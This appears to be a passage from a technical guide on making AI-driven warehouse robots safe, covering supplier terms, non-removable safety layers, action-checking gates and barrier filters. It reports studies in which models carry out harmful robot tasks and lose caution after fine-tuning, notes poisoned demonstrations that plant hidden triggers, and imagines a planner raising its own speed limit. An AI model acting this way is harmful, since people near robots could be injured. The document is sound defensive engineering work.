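An automatic substitution would be worse. On 8 October, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. This affected the general-purpose model, not the robot planner, but if a supplier did the same with a planner, a robot could start its next task with a model the integrator had never tested, while the name in the code stayed the same. It would be better for the request to fail and the robot to stop safely. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to update its models quickly as an advantage. That is true for capability, but its customers need to know whether they can stay on the old version.

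Integrators can make sure a downloaded model has not changed by storing the file and comparing its checksum before each start, but they also need a licence that lets them keep using it. The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026) grants a perpetual and irrevocable licence, which ends only if the user sues over patents or copyright. An earlier licence (NVIDIA, 2025) was less secure because the company could change the terms to comply with new laws, and users had to accept the changes or stop using the model. But the 2026 agreement supplies models "as is", so it does not oblige NVIDIA to repair a dangerous flaw.

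Intrinsic promises repairs and advance notice of updates, but it requires customers to install critical updates, including those that address risks of injury, within 15 days. After that, it can suspend access or install the update itself. The deadline makes sense if the old software is dangerous, but the update could change how a robot behaves before the integrator has retested it. The robot must also contact Intrinsic's servers at least once a month, or the software may stop working. An integrator should find out whether the software could stop while the robot is holding a load above a person.

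### Response times and the interface

Google warns that complex requests, detailed images and more extensive reasoning all make its planner slower. Integrators need to know how long the slowest answers take, as well as the average, because the slowest answers cause the trouble. Suppose the application sends one request per second and one answer in a thousand takes longer than three seconds. In an eight-hour shift, the robot sends 28,800 requests and gets about 29 late answers. If the base is moving at one metre per second, it will have travelled more than three metres from the scene each late answer describes.

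The supplier can measure the delay on its servers, but only the integrator can measure the delay over the whole path, including the warehouse's wireless network. This matters even more when a remote model generates the robot's movements. 中村 notes that Physical Intelligence acknowledged connection problems in some of its early deployments. The integrator therefore needs its own timer to discard late answers, regardless of what the supplier has promised.

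Small details of the interface can also be dangerous. Google's planner gives an object's position in an image with the vertical coordinate first, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The point [200, 700] is near the top and towards the right, perhaps a box on a high shelf. A programmer who assumed the horizontal coordinate came first would send the arm towards a point low on the left, where someone might be kneeling. NVIDIA's apple model takes a number that identifies the type of robot and uses a separate decoder for each type, so a wrong number could turn a sensible plan into the wrong joint movements.

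The specification must also state which limits protect people. Intrinsic lets developers set a maximum speed in its software, but warns that this setting only affects the motions the software generates and does not replace the robot's own safety system. An integrator who overlooked the warning might leave the safety system's speed limit at its factory value. When the safety layer blocks a movement, the planner must receive a signal, or it may continue as if the movement had been completed.

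### Logs and incident reports

Suppliers keep logs for their own purposes. For paid services, Google keeps prompts and responses for a limited period, solely to detect prohibited uses and meet legal obligations. It also collects details such as software errors and whether a safety filter was triggered, but its terms do not promise customers a copy. Since July, developers have been able to view logs of some calls in a Google dashboard. These logs help, but an integrator investigating a crushed hand three months after the accident should have its own record of the robot's sensor data and actions. It needs the supplier to provide other information, such as the exact model version and any server faults.

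Integrators need to report incidents to the model supplier, and the supplier needs to pass those reports on to other customers. If a robot in Leeds fails to recognise a picker in a dark hooded jacket, the supplier should hear about it, and so should a warehouse in Lyon that uses the same model. NVIDIA asks users to report risks and security vulnerabilities, but the terms from Google, NVIDIA and Intrinsic contain no promise to tell other customers what happened. Intrinsic's critical updates would deliver a fix, but an integrator also needs to know the cause, because the quickest way to protect people may be to close an aisle.

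### When the supplier excludes the intended use

An integrator may want to certify a robot for work that the model's supplier has excluded. A safety layer outside the AI core can make up for that exclusion for a particular hazard if it keeps the hazard under control whatever the model does. The integrator can test this by imagining that the AI core sends random commands.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a person. Its safety layer caps the base at 1 metre per second, and the laser scanner and brakes together need 0.5 seconds to stop it. In that time, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres, and the robot covers at most 0.5. The scanner must therefore trigger the stop at a distance of at least 1.3 metres, plus an allowance for measurement errors. None of these numbers depends on the model, so the integrator can demonstrate them with a scanner, brakes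 and speed limiter that have reliability ratings, without evidence from the model supplier.

NVIDIA now sells products for both sides of this division. It disclaims functional safety for GR00T N1.6, but it offers computers and software for safety functions under the name Halos for Robotics, along with an inspection lab (NVIDIA, 2026). All About Circuits explains that the lab assesses some of these parts in advance. A robot manufacturer can then have its use of them inspected and take the certificate to a certification body. The certificate covers the safety parts and does not make GR00T's outputs more reliable.

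No such calculation exists for the drain cleaner on top of the tissue boxes. A scanner cannot detect that the pile is unstable or that the bottles contain something corrosive. For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind advises using an embodied reasoning model for this kind of judgement, but it excludes its own such model, ER 2, from safety-critical work. An integrator can follow both pieces of guidance by using ER 2 as an extra precaution and claiming no risk reduction for it in the assessment. The hazard then needs another solution. For instance, the warehouse's inventory system could be set never to assign drain cleaner to the robot. This would replace a difficult judgement with a simple rule, provided that the inventory is correct.

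An external layer also fails if it has no safe command to replace the model's. For example, a humanoid that relies on the model for balance could fall on someone when the layer cuts the model off. An integrator would have to use a separate controller for balance, as Google DeepMind recommends.

A safety layer, however good, does not change the contract. NVIDIA leaves the decision to users, who take on the risk. Its 2026 agreement lets an integrator offer customers its own warranty, but the integrator must then cover any resulting claims against NVIDIA. Google's exclusion is a prohibition, and on the broad reading it would apply however good the scanner and brakes were. The integrator could ask for a written exception or choose another model. It could also fence people out while the robot works, but a malfunction could still damage property, which the exclusion also mentions.

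## Safety layers that the AI model cannot remove or override

A scanner set to trigger at 1.3 metres protects a picker only while the scanner works and the warehouse robot's base cannot exceed 1 metre per second. If someone raises that cap to 2 metres per second, 1.3 metres is at least half a metre too short. An integrator therefore has to show that the safety layer is adequate and that it will still be in place, with the same settings, when it is needed.

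Kim and colleagues call a safety layer non-bypassable if every perception, plan and command that affects movement must pass through it before reaching the robot's hardware. This definition specifies where the layer sits, but not who could remove or loosen it.

### Removable by whom

A safety layer is non-removable by a given party if that party can neither move the motors without the layer's permission nor relax the layer's limits. Whether a layer is non-removable can differ for the AI core, the operator, a software update and a person standing next to the robot with tools.

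The AI core can only affect what its outputs reach. If it outputs only arm positions, it cannot change a speed limit. But a planner works by calling tools, and an integrator might have given it a tool for switching speed settings, or let it run code on the computer that stores them. The model might misuse this access without any ill intent, for example by raising the speed limit because the robot was behind schedule.

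Unlike the AI core, operators have access to the safety settings, and they sometimes have a reason to weaken them. A shift manager whose robot stops forty times a day for passing pickers may want to shrink the scanner's zone and may know the password needed to do it.

An update can remove or break a safety layer that nobody on site can change. The supplier's installer might overwrite the robot's whole disk, including the safety program, or change a message format so that the layer reads centimetres as metres.

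A person with physical access can bypass a safety layer without touching the software. A technician can disable an emergency stop button by joining two terminals with a piece of wire. No design can indefinitely resist someone with tools and time, so the realistic aim is to make tampering slow and easy to notice. A locked cabinet helps with that, but it does not protect against updates sent over the network.

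### Inside the model or outside it

Developers disagree about whether a robot's safety should come from training its AI core or from something outside the model. Kim and colleagues describe both positions, then argue for an outside layer.

One approach is to train the model itself to avoid dangerous actions, by rewarding behaviour that human raters prefer, training it on written principles, or including safety examples from the earliest stage of training. Kim and colleagues accept that these methods improve typical behaviour, but object that when a well-trained model does make a mistake, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. They also point out that real-world datasets contain very few catastrophes, so a model is trained least on the cases that matter most.

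EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the opposing view. The idea of separating safety control from the main controller is older than today's robot models, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) credits the Simplex architecture with pioneering it. In that design, a highly assured controller can override one that performs better but has had less verification. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the same separation in many safety-critical robots, where the complex controller may run only while monitors confirm that the safety rules can still be enforced in the robot's current conditions. Kim and colleagues add that the external safety layer should share no parameters or training objectives with the AI core, and as little training data as possible.

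Some hazards have no good safety layer outside the model, which strengthens the case for training the model itself to avoid them. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0, an early model in the π series, on a real robot arm. It used pairs of tasks that need much the same movement but differ in whether the result is dangerous. One pair involved handing objects to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin. After training on safe tasks only, the robot completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers then added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot starts a dangerous task, approaches the objects and withdraws. Dangerous completions fell to 0.4%, while success on the safe tasks barely changed, from 46.0% to 47.4%. A speed limit could not have blocked only the dangerous tasks, because the safe and dangerous movements were so similar.

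The same researchers tested a separate vision-language model as a judge that could make the robot hold still. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. But despite being outside the AI core, it missed all the property hazards (damage to or loss of people's belongings) and raised false alarms in a third of the harmless fire scenes.

Trained caution is also inconsistent. In simulation, most of the failures that remained after refusal training came from pairs with nearly identical scenes and movements. The refusal demonstrations used the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the 0.4% is probably a poor guide to hazards that nobody thought to include. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports an example from Robocurve, a company that benchmarks robots. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll, but none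 of 80 requests for other dangerous actions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster.

An integrator can use both refusal training and a limit outside the model, such as a speed cap, but they support different safety claims. Refusal training lowers the rate of dangerous actions on the hazards in the test set, while a speed cap applies to every command, including those no tester imagined. The claim about crushed legs should therefore rest on the limit outside the model. A speed cap does not help when the hazard is drain cleaner placed on soft boxes, so training may be the best protection available there, short of keeping the bottles away from the robot.

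*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the robot's software into a large controller, which interprets images and instructions, and a small safety module, which produces the final action. The module receives a short summary from the controller and simple signals, such as distances measured by laser. It is small because tools for mathematical proof work only on small networks. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) instead adds operating limits as the final layer of the model and reports consistently safe execution with little loss of performance.

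In both designs, the large learned model cannot skip the check. But if the final layer is stored in the same file as the model, anyone who updates the model can easily replace or remove the layer too.

### What adaptation does to a model's caution

An integrator who relies on trained caution needs to know whether it survives adaptation to the robot. Measurements from 2026 are discouraging.

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) compared models before and after robot training. Their instructions all named ordinary kitchen tasks, and only the stated reason varied. One instruction asked the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful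 instruction above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Before robot training, the probes scored almost 1. When the instruction only implied the harm, robot training lowered the score by 0.27 in one family of models and 0.20 in the other. When the instruction stated the harm explicitly, the drops were 0.14 and 0.03, respectively. The information may still be in the network in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers also could not separate the effects of general robot training from those of the final tuning on these tasks.

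In simulation, π0.5 completed 95% to 97% of the harmful requests and 97% of the harmless ones. The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the 560 requests that included a reason, whether harmful or not, because it could not handle the extra sentence. Testing it with only harmful requests would therefore have made it look safe.

Even harmless training data can make a robot more dangerous. Chen and colleagues adapted four VLAs using only safe demonstrations. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 succeeded at 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation. This arguably reflects greater skill more than reduced caution, since the early versions could complete almost no tasks. Either way, the integrator has a robot that gets better at stacking drain cleaner in the wrong place as it learns to stack tissue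 boxes.

Completion rates can also hide near misses. In a task where the robot pushed an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA finished in 34% of attempts and another called VLA-Adapter in 36%. But NORA came close to finishing in 62% of attempts, against 46% for VLA-Adapter, so it would be the more dangerous of the two if its grip were steadier.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision-language model on a narrow set of harmful examples worsened its behaviour on unrelated tasks, even when only 10% of the data was harmful. Those were not robot data, and recordings of people moving boxes are not harmful in that sense. Deliberate tampering is a more plausible risk for a warehouse. Li and colleagues warn that a small share of poisoned demonstrations can plant a hidden trigger in a VLA that still performs its normal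 tasks well.

The same model can be less cautious when controlling a robot than in chat, as Alt's tests showed. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drop in caution in Claude models and links it to their frequent failure to understand the simulated surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

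Misunderstanding the scene is only one cause. When Grover asked GPT-6 Astra in advance whether it would carry out 15 hazardous instructions, it said no to all 15. While controlling the arm, it refused none of them and mentioned the harm in only 3 of 464 calls. The model could make the right judgement, but the control program did not prompt it to do so.

### Keeping the layer separate

If the safety layer is a program on the AI core's computer, a crash or an overheated chip can stop both the layer and the AI core. A separate processor keeps running, but it needs its own power supply, because otherwise one blown fuse can disable both computers. It also needs its own clock, because a layer that takes the time from the AI computer cannot detect when that computer's clock has stalled.

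When the two programs have to share a processor, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into several virtual machines) can give each program its own memory and computing time. Sharing a processor saves hardware, but a flaw in the hypervisor or the chip affects both programs.

The robot should move only if the AI core commands a movement and the safety layer allows it. Engineers can enforce this with a relay in the motors' power supply that only the safety layer can close. The safety layer can then cut the power without interpreting the command, and the AI core cannot restore it.

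The AI core may still send information to the safety layer, provided that this can only tighten the limits. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. Their system increases the clearance from 0.3 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 metre because the pan is hot. An AI core that recognises the pan could usefully request the larger distance, but it should have no way to request less than the default.

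Software signing protects the program itself from tampering. The publisher signs each version with a secret key, and the robot uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the file. A valid signature shows where a program came from, but the program may still be faulty. If one key covers both the AI core and the safety layer, an update to the model can also replace the safety layer. Using a separate key for each, held by different people, prevents this.

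The safety controller stores its limits, such as maximum speed, where the AI computer cannot change them, and accepts changes only from someone with a key or password. A sensible setup lets the shift manager lower the speed limit from 1 metre per second to 0.5, but allows only the integrator to raise it, after a new risk assessment.

The table gives a rough comparison of what each measure does against each party.

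| Measure | AI core | Operator | Software update | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processor, power and clock | Strong, if the AI core cannot reach its settings | None | Protects against updates to the AI computer | None |
| Isolated partitions | Good, if the hypervisor is sound | None | Protects if updates reach only one partition | None |
| Relay that only the layer can close | Strong | None | Fails if the update changes the layer | A piece of wire defeats it |
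| Signed software | Blocks altered programs | Little | Blocks forged updates but not faulty genuine ones | Blocks altered files but not altered wiring |
| Locked limits | Good | Good, if the operator has no key | An update may reset them | Partial |
| Sealed cabinet | None | Some | None | Slows tampering and leaves traces |

### NVIDIA Halos as an example

According to NVIDIA, its Halos for Robotics combines several of these measures. Its IGX Thor computer has main processors for AI and a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks, and input and output lines. NVIDIA says the island is physically isolated from the main processors. When the computer's built-in monitors detect a hardware error, they report it to the island and to a separate safety microcontroller.

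The software, Halos Core, comes in two versions. One runs applications on Linux and has separate software for the island and the microcontroller. The other adds a hypervisor that keeps the AI in one virtual machine, running Linux, and the safety functions in another, running the real-time operating system QNX. A further component, the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, connects sensors over a network. It authenticates each device and encrypts the data, so an intruder could not easily substitute a fake scanner.

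In the warehouse robot, the AI core would run under Linux, and the safety island would read the laser scanner and control the relay. If the isolation works as NVIDIA describes, even a malfunction affecting everything on the Linux side could not close that relay.

NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", meaning engineers can use it in a safety function up to that level. The complete function, including scanner, wiring and brakes, must still meet SIL 3 requirements to get that rating. NVIDIA rates the sensor bridge's safety protocol only SIL 2, so a stopping function that depended on that link alone could not qualify for SIL 3. The island and the AI processors are also in the same computer module, so they may share a circuit board and cooling. NVIDIA lists temperature, voltage and clock monitors among its defences against faults that could affect both the island and the processors.

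Much of this is hard for an outsider to check. NVIDIA cites assessments by two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, but it shares its application note on using the system for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement. Both versions of Halos Core are in early access, and NVIDIA says its robotics middleware is not yet for safety applications. An integrator should ask for the certificates and their conditions. The integrator also has to decide who may change the limits, because an isolated processor will apply them even if they are set wrong.

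### EU rules on tampering and locked limits

The EU's Machinery Regulation makes some of these precautions legal requirements. According to Phoenix Contact's *Safety meets Cybersecurity*, manufacturers must comply by 20 January 2027, and point 1.1.9 of Annex III, "Protection against corruption", is new. Corruption here means accidental or deliberate changes to software, data or certain hardware.

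Under point 1.2.1 of the Council of the EU (2023) text, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A shift manager could still lower a robot's speed cap, as long as the slower speed created no new hazard.

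Under point 1.1.9, connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them "adequately". The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Point 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and safety software versions that remains available for five years after each upload.

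For hardware, the duty to collect evidence covers components that give access to critical software. That duty might not cover a wire placed across the terminals of a stop button. But point 1.2.1 separately requires protective devices to stay fully effective or give a stop command, so a design that a single wire can disable without detection would be hard to justify.

These two points set the required results and leave the methods to the manufacturer. They do not mention separate processors or digital signatures, or specify how much protection is adequate. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. A safety layer can enforce the boundary of an aisle fairly easily, but the limits of a task are much harder to put into a rule.

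### When one cause defeats both safeguards

A safety layer that nobody can remove may still fail at the same time as the AI core. Suppose the AI core proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours, and the layer misses one such action in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous actions get through per hour, or one every million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous proposals have a cause that always defeats the layer as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is the rate of dangerous proposals, m the share that the layer misses independently and c the share with a common cause, the rate becomes:

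p × [c + (1 − c) × m] = 0.01 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001] ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

That is about once in 14 months, roughly 100 times as often. In a fleet of 200 robots running continuously, a dangerous action would get through every two days. Improving the layer so that it missed only one independent case in a million would reduce the total by only about 1%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Refusal training can help more because it lowers p. If training cut dangerous proposals tenfold, including those with a common cause, the final rate would also fall tenfold.

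A separate safety layer often would not catch the AI model's mistake if both rely on the same sensor. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes an action model and a safety layer that share a camera view, which a pallet blocks. If a picker were kneeling behind the pallet, the action model would receive an image of an apparently empty aisle and propose driving through. The safety layer would have its own processor, power supply, clock and signed software, but it would receive the same image and permit the movement. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not prevent this, because nothing in the image or the request suggests harm.

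A second sensor helps only if the pallet does not block it too. A laser scanner next to the camera would have much the same blind spot, whereas a camera on the ceiling might show the picker. NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint adds fixed cameras around the site, but it uses AI to interpret their images. If that AI and the robot's AI core both failed to recognise kneeling people, the better view would not help.

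Stanford Law School also suggests cautious behaviour when something blocks the robot's view, and physical restrictions on the workspace. The robot could treat the space behind a pallet as occupied and move past it slowly, or the warehouse could ban pallets from the corners of aisles. Neither measure requires a model to recognise a person.

Models can share blind spots even when they run on separate equipment. Kim and colleagues concede that this weakens their proposal when the outside layer is an AI model, because models from different suppliers may have learned from the same data or passed the same evaluations. Buying the planner and the judge from different companies therefore does not prove that they are independent. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how strongly two models' failures are related.

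Measuring c in ordinary operation would take far too long. To keep the common-cause contribution to 10⁻⁶ per hour in the example, c could be no more than one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous proposals without a common-cause failure, or three million hours of running at one proposal per 100 hours. An integrator therefore has to look for common causes in the design, by listing every sensor, power line, update channel and training dataset that the AI core and the safety layer share. The integrator can then deliberately provoke common-cause failures, for instance by parking a pallet in front of the camera with a dummy behind it.

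## Checking an action before the robot carries it out

A safety layer that nobody can remove still has to decide which of the AI core's commands to let through. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner proposes carrying a box down an aisle to the packing table, and other software turns that plan into 20 speed commands a second for the base. The base's speed limit is now 1.2 metres per second, up from the 1 metre per second assumed so far. Some faults exist before the robot moves, such as a plan to put a box of drain cleaner on a soft pile. Others arise on the way, as when a picker steps into the aisle.

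### The decision gate and the action gate

Kim and colleagues propose one check for each kind of fault. A decision gate screens the plan, and an action gate screens each motor command just before it reaches the hardware.

| | Decision gate | Action gate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Carry this box to that table by this aisle | Drive at 1.2 m/s for the next 50 milliseconds |
| Inputs | The plan, the instruction, camera images, site rules, estimates of uncertainty | The command, measured speed and position, distance to people and obstacles, fixed limits |
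| Possible decisions | Approve, reject and request a new plan, ask a person | Pass, slow or redirect, block |
| Time available | Often several seconds, if the robot is standing still | One control cycle, which is 50 milliseconds at 20 commands a second |

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, lists five possible outcomes of checking a proposed action. The check can authorise the action, modify it, block it, replace it with a fallback such as a safe stop, or escalate it to a person. The robot should store every decision so that investigators can reconstruct it later.

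The decision gate has plenty of time before the robot sets off, but once the robot is moving, the situation can change faster than a large model can judge it. Li and colleagues describe designs in which the slow, reasoning part of the defence runs about once a second. At 1.2 metres per second, the base travels about 1.2 metres between judgements. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the action gate apply cautious adjustments while the decision gate finishes, so the robot might move forward slowly in the meantime.

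Two strict gates can also leave a robot unable to act. In Kim and colleagues' hot-pan example, a fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot partway through its task, still holding the pan. They propose that the decision gate reject the plan only once the action gate can no longer keep the pan far enough from children.

### Whether the robot can stop in time

The action gate's most basic question is whether the robot could stop before it hit something. Or gives the distance it needs as:

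d = v × τ + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, a is the braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. In Or's example, a mobile robot moving through a warehouse aisle at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres.

Suppose a stack of pallets hides part of the aisle, and the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The gate must reject the command or slow the robot, regardless of the AI core's confidence. Setting d to 0.8 and solving for v gives a maximum speed of about 1.04 m/s.

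Sensor readings are never exact, so a cautious gate tests the command against every state the robot could plausibly be in. Or writes this as a worst case:

q(a) = the largest value of cₖ(a, s) over all states s in U and all constraints k

In this formula, a is the proposed command, not the braking deceleration. U is the set of states that fit the sensor readings, allowing for their errors. Each cₖ is a constraint, which the command satisfies when cₖ is zero or less. The gate authorises the command only if q(a) ≤ 0.

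The stopping-distance constraint is the distance the robot needs to stop minus the clearance. If the robot needs 0.95 metres and a sensor measures 1.0 metre of clearance, the result is 0.95 − 1.0 = −0.05, which passes. But if the sensor could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the worst case is 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, so the gate blocks the action.

This guarantee holds only if the true state lies inside U, the list of constraints includes the one that matters, and the formula describes the robot correctly. If a wet floor halved the robot's braking deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the robot would need 1.4 metres to stop instead of 0.95, and a gate still using 1.6 m/s² would approve dangerous speeds.

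Or's review focuses mainly on the first assumption. In its example, a robot has an out-of-date map that does not show a pallet. The instruction "move to the target pallet" passes its check because it is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the command because it treats the map as valid. This is what Or calls a silent failure, since nothing crashes and no alarm sounds. To catch it, the gate also has to check the evidence, for instance by refusing to rely on a map or scan older than a set limit.

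### The separation distance for people

Or's formula works for a pallet, but a picker may be walking towards the robot. The rule for people in collaborative robot standards adds the distance they could cover. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives it as:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₚ is the protective separation distance. Sₕ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before braking starts, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

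The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 made the formulas part of the standard's requirements by moving them into a normative annex, and linked them more explicitly to functional safety. The standard doesn't apply to places open to the public, so it covers the warehouse aisle but not a shop.

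The related standard ISO 13855 sets an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking person, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. Or's robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to brake, so the person could cover 1.6 metres before it stops. If the 0.2-metre margin is taken as the sum of C, Z_d and Z_r, the separation distance is 1.6 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 2.55 metres, almost three times the distance for a pallet. If the picker is 0.8 metres away and approaching, the highest permitted speed falls from 1.04 m/s to about 0.15 m/s.

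The result depends heavily on the integrator's inputs. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. In the warehouse, that assumption would shorten the distance to 1.75 metres, too little for a picker in a hurry. The delays must also be worst-case values, not averages. For a humanoid, even the stopping time is uncertain, because it depends on the balance controller and where the robot is in its stride.

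A robot can slow down gradually instead of stopping abruptly at this distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with two fields. The robot runs at full speed while the outer field is empty, slows steadily as a person crosses it, and stops when they enter the inner one. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual practice of assuming people walk at a constant speed causes unnecessary stops. Their controller also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get.

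### Moving a command back inside the limits

Instead of refusing a command, a safety filter can replace it with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. Mathematicians call this a projection:

a* = the command b in A that makes ‖b − a‖ smallest

A is the set of permitted commands, a is the AI core's proposed command, and ‖b − a‖ is the distance between a and its replacement b. If a robot has not yet started moving and has 0.8 metres of clear space before any fixed obstacle, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.2 m/s to 1.04 m/s, its projection onto A. For an arm, the filter might bend the path slightly to avoid a picker's shoulder.

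A projection works only if software can calculate the constraints and at least one command is permitted. The projection can also come too late. If the robot is travelling at 1.2 m/s when only 0.8 metres remain, no command can slow it to 1.04 m/s instantly. Full braking would still stop it in 0.75 metres, leaving 5 centimetres of the 20-centimetre margin.

Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how quickly a robot may approach the edge of the safe set. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. Every command must then satisfy:

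ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The term ḣ(x, a) is the rate at which h would change under the command a. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so it allows a faster approach when there is more room.

Suppose h is the gap in metres between a gripper and a glass bottle, and the gap may shrink no faster than α(h) = 10h metres per second. The limit is 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 centimetres, 0.1 m/s when it is 1 centimetre, and zero when there is no gap. A gripper that starts away from the bottle and stays within this limit therefore never touches it.

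That works for a light arm that can change speed almost immediately. The same function would let the wheeled base travel at 1.2 m/s when it is 12 centimetres from a shelf, although braking alone takes 45 centimetres. An integrator would have to define h differently for the base, for instance as the clearance minus the full stopping distance.

### Safety filters on VLA models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that plugs in after an existing VLA and needs no retraining. It works as follows:

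1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
2. A second model finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space.
3. Software fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the object and another around the gripper.
4. At each control step, the filter picks the command closest to the VLA's that satisfies the barrier condition for the two ellipsoids.

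In a simulated test of 1,600 attempts at household tasks with obstacles in the way, the vision-language-action model π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of attempts by itself and in 68.9% with a filter that checked its actions before the robot carried them out. The filter also raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked things over in front of its target less often. It added 0.356 milliseconds to each step.

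The theorem guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the filter has identified the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of the attempts. The first model sometimes named the wrong object, or the software trimmed away part of the object's shape. The filter also covered only the gripper, so the forearm could still hit things.

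*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the design to the wrist and forearm and made the ellipsoid follow a moving object. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with moving hazards, the share of attempts that disturbed the hazard fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. Moving the hazard by just over a millimetre counted as a disturbance. The share with recorded contact between the robot and the hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps.

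Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. This is encouraging, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the failure rate is low enough for use around people. Agarwal reran AEGIS on the original benchmark and measured collisions in 30.75% of attempts, very close to the rate Hu and colleagues reported.

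An integrator should check what such a filter does when no command satisfies every constraint. Agarwal's version logs the problem and executes the VLA's original command. That is acceptable in an experiment with bottles, but the warehouse robot would need to move to a safe state instead. Agarwal also states that the mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and a safe starting position, and treats the results with moving hazards as purely empirical.

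Both filters depend on a language model to name the hazard. In six of 624 simulated attempts, Agarwal's system used the wrong name and guarded a different object. An integrator can use such a filter to prevent broken bottles, but the claim that the base will stop for a picker should rest on the scanner, because the scanner does not have to identify what it detects.

Filtering can also disrupt the VLA's behavior. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, and the model then sometimes behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the model on more varied demonstrations, which include positions like those the filter creates. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but left the task unfinished in 1.5% of attempts without a filter and 21.9% with one guarding the gripper, wrist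 and forearm.

### Force limits, rules and judges

Geometric filters and force limits both ignore what an object is. Standards let a robot touch a person if the contact is gentle enough, and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers turn a permitted energy into a speed limit. If the body behaves like a spring, the limit is:

v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)

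F_max is the highest permitted force on the body part, and k is the body part's stiffness. The combined mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ, where mᵣ and mₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The calculation gives the same result for a bottle of water and an equally heavy bottle of drain cleaner.

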